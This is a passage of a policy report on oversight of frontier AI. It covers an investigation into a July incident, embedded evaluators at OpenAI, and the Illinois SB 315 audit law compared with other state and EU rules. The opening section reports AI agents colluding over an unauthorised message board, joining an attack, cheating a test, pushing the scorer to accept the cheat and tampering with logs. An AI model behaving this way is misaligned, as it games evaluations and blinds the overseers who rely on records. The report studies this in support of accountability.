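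The investigators could read records of what the agents had done and written. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

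OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder, but the investigation led METR to conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that reason for breaking in. The investigators had to be careful with the evidence because 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

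Their account has two important limits. First, OpenAI defined the incident as the week from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to it. That week leaves out earlier incidents during training, which might show where the behaviour came from, and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Second, OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that it had disclosed every redaction that was important to its conclusions, but readers have to take this on trust. Aviation investigators, by contrast, decide how far back to look and can demand the records.

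METR had already called for companies to log incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI's invitation is evidence that a company will sometimes agree to this after an incident it can't keep secret.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI's offices

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four evaluators on 16 November.

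| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
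| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Of the assessors' roles, Goodfire's is the least like an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's staff improve their models.

The other three will see much more than most earlier evaluators did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw reasoning, internal tests, transcripts from past training and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI refuses a request for more, Transluce can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights are valuable because they let readers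 tell whether an assessor found nothing or was not allowed to look.

But Transluce itself says this is still well short of what an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These conditions give an employee who knows about an ignored warning reason to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it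 expects to deepen the arrangement.

The pilots seem to exceed Brundage and colleagues' first assurance level in what assessors can see, but not to reach the second, since nobody is examining OpenAI as a whole. Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's safety committee will get the full report. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model, so if Transluce found the same tendency in another one, only the committee would be told.

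## Illinois and the United States: compulsory audits of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. By contrast, the outside assessors at OpenAI's offices are there at the company's invitation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require audits of frontier developers. No company has undergone one yet, so the only evidence of how the audits will work is the wording of the law and the record of similar audits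 elsewhere.

### California and New York: frameworks without an audit

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the duties in New York's RAISE Act begin in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A company that promises to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and then skips a test, breaks the law. But neither law requires an outside audit that could detect the violation.

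An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030. To win over opponents, lawmakers dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
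|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company can therefore write one framework for all three states. If it does, the Illinois auditor will also be checking the promises it makes under the other two laws.

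### Who needs an audit

SB 315 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To perform that many, 25,000 chips that each did 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 116 days. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and needs an audit.

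A smaller frontier developer still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. However, the law's main penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what Illinois could do if a smaller one ignored these duties.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

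### What the auditor must do

The auditor examines whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's framework, reports on new models, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and public statements about risk. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, except where the developer has made promises about these matters in its framework.

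In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

The law requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors of company accounts have such standards, as well as detailed accounting rules to check the figures against. Nobody has written the equivalent for frontier safety frameworks, so the first auditors will have to decide how many releases to examine and how serious a lapse must be to count as material.

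An auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. No public body has to approve the auditor.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years the same firm can audit a developer. It also doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest. If such a contract doesn't count, a firm could advise a developer on its framework and audit the same framework months later.

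The rules on access are stronger. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies. But the access rule refers to "materials", with no mention of interviews or running the model, so an auditor who wants either would do well to put it in the contract.

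### One company's first audit

Suppose a company in Chicago earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

1. By 1 January 2027 it files a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming its owners and contacts, and pays its share of the cost of running the scheme. It can't lawfully develop or operate the model in Illinois without one, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.
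2. On 1 January 2028 it publishes its framework. One promise is that if a model scores 60% or more on a test of weapons-related laboratory knowledge, the company will add filters before release. Another is that the chief safety officer will approve each release in writing after seeing the results.
3. In September 2028 it hires an accounting firm, which brings in two specialists in frontier safety.
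4. The auditors turn each promise into something they can check. For the second one, they compare the date of the last test result with the date of the approval.
5. They work in a locked room at the company's office, reading full test results and approval emails. For one of the year's five releases, the officer signed four days before the tests finished.
6. The company explains that an engineer had told the officer the early results looked fine. The auditors decide that the lapse is material, because the officer approved a model without the evidence the framework requires. They recommend software that blocks a release until the results are in.
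7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It keeps the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.
8. The Attorney General decides whether to sue over the early approval, since failing to follow one's own framework is a violation. The most a court could impose for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.05% of this company's yearly revenue.

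The date in step 3 matters because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record to examine. The law requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### Following a framework is different from being safe

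Suppose the company's next model scores 58% on the laboratory test. That is below 60%, so the company releases it without the extra filters, and the auditors correctly report that it followed its framework.

The model could still be dangerous. On a test with 200 questions, a model whose true ability is 62% would score below 60% by chance about a quarter of the time. The test may also measure the wrong thing, such as textbook knowledge when the real obstacle for a would-be attacker is fixing failed experiments. Nobody outside the company has agreed that 60% is where the danger starts. An auditor can raise these doubts in the recommendations, but they don't make the company non-compliant.

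Conversely, the release that the officer approved four days early may have been harmless, but the report still lists it as a material deviation.

The company can also change the threshold, for example from 60% to 75%. It must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the auditors will check its releases against 75%. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

Section 10 of the law brings the audit closer to the question of safety by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditors have to consider whether a score of 58% supports that claim. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but the auditors still have to look at the evidence to judge whether a statement was reasonable.

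The company also can't change the legal definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on harm to thousands of people, while the law's threshold is just over 50. An auditor in Illinois would want to know what a company does about risks between those two levels, such as an attack that might kill 200 people.

### What the public and the state will see

A developer may redact its published audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

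A recent voluntary assessment suggests how much redaction could remove from published audits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say when its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

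SB 315 gives auditors no such right. The developer decides what to remove and writes the explanation. A reader of the Chicago company's report might learn that a removed paragraph contained trade secrets, but not that the auditors' main criticism depended on it.

State officials are also entitled only to the redacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Act sets out no procedure for this. The Attorney General could presumably demand a report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

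### Models below the compute threshold

The 10²⁶-operation threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, but it may already be missing many of them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his statement is better evidence than an outside estimate.

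The Illinois definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but counting them would not bring these models under the law. Anthropic's figure already includes both, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed the threshold.

If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, and Illinois can require it to have an audit. But most of the duties attach to frontier models, so they would not reach the smaller ones:

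| Duty | Model above 10²⁶ | Smaller model from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
| Yearly audit | Covers it through the framework | Covers it only if the company put it in the framework |
| Report before release | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Required within 72 hours | Encouraged |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
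| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |

The company could therefore pass its audit even if the auditor never examines the model that most of its customers use. It could include that model in its framework, as companies often do in voluntary frameworks. But it can be fined for breaking a promise in the framework, so a cautious company has a reason to leave smaller models out.

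These duties don't apply to a company with no model above the threshold, because it isn't a frontier developer. It is less clear whether they apply to a company that used to have one. California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, while Illinois's covers a person who "trains" one. A developer in Illinois that trained its last such model in 2026 might therefore argue in 2028 that it no longer qualifies.

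It is also unclear how the definition treats models derived from larger ones. A fine-tuned version of a model above the threshold stays above it, because the definition adds the new training to the old. But if a company trains a small new model on a large model's answers, a common way to get similar abilities at lower cost, the large model's training probably doesn't count toward the threshold.

The gap is likely to grow. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds each year, the rate in Anthropic's example. An equally capable model would need 10²⁶ operations next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, a third of the threshold.

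In 2025, forecasters expected the opposite problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Both problems could occur, since many models may exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper, while some of the most capable ones stay below it.

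Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would be a simple fix. The revenue test would still exempt start-ups from audits, though more of them would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A better fix might be to require every large frontier developer's framework to cover all models that could pose a catastrophic risk, whatever their size. Another possible measure, which Kaplan discusses as the basis for a limit on AI development, is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out what the model learns later from reinforcement learning.

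Illinois can change the number only by passing a new law. The agency's first report on the Act, which may recommend updates, is due in January 2029, a year after the audits begin. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definitions sooner, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

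### Europe's audits of online platforms

The nearest precedent already in force is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, and X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must reach a reasonable level of assurance. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, as happened in many of the first reports. Readers therefore have to check the conclusion on each duty to tell a minor lapse from a serious failure. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify rejecting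 any of them.

| | EU platform audits | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | One of three grades, with reasonable assurance | Whether the developer "substantially complied" |
| Auditor's other work for the client | None on the audited subjects for a year before and after | No specific rule |
| Longest time with one client | Ten years | No limit |
| Regulator's copy | Complete | Redacted |
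| Response to recommendations | Required within a month | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with revenue of $500 million, 6% would be $30 million.

The European audits also show how hard it is to audit against vague criteria. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections, but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Auditors relied heavily on benchmarks and definitions that the platforms supplied. This makes it easier to confirm that a platform assessed a risk than to judge whether it did enough to reduce it. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones of most interest to readers.

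Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, has argued that regular audits lead platforms to favour what they can count and document over careful judgment about what people post. An AI developer could similarly write promises that are easy to audit and leave out those that are harder to audit.

### Other American proposals

According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California passed two laws in 2026 that set up a framework for certifying independent AI auditors, with a register that must be fully working by 1 January 2029. These are probably SB 813, on standards for outside assessment, and AB 1405, on a register of auditors. Neither requires an audit of any model. The register could help Illinois identify competent auditors, but it may not be ready until a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin.

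California may add duties for developers. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, lawmakers introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A stricter bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Virginia has been more cautious, and its HB 797 provides for a study.

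Proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

There are few competent evaluators, and a slow licensing process could shut out small research groups while large accounting firms pass easily. Without licensing, however, a developer can pick the most lenient evaluator. The White House's agreement with AI companies has raised a similar objection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the agreement's treatment of independent assessments a giant loophole. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

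A federal law could replace the Illinois audit in two ways. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could also override state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, although the company said the wording was not precise enough and it would rewrite it.

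### The case for and against the Illinois audit

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The audit's most likely benefit is the more modest one of giving companies a reason to keep their promises and records in order, because an outsider will compare the two. Staff who want to delay a release until the tests are finished can also point to the coming audit. The audit should be best at deterring lapses that show up in the records, such as an approval dated before the test results.

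Levi and colleagues warn companies about a growing patchwork of state laws. So far the three laws are similar enough that most of the extra burden comes from the audit. That burden is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, although an audit also takes up safety staff's time.

Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors, which is a more serious problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Illinois already collects fees from large developers to run its scheme, so if lawmakers changed the hiring rule, the state could also assign the auditors and pay them from a central fund, as researchers did for pollution audits in Gujarat.

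The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. SB 315 does fairly well on the first point because it covers loss of control and risks from models used only inside the company. However, it may miss smaller models that are just as capable.

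It does worse on the second, though largely by design. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the Act, because they didn't happen in a single incident and the model did none of the three things the law lists. The Act also doesn't cover biased or unreliable answers. Other laws may cover these harms, but a reader who sees that a company has passed its "AI safety audit" could easily assume the auditors checked for them.

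That assumption could also help the company more than the public. The Chicago company could quote a finding of substantial compliance in its advertising, or in court after an accident, even though the auditors never judged whether 60% was a safe threshold. Illinois could reduce this risk by requiring the published summary to say which models the audit covered, whether the auditors tested any of them, and whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusions.
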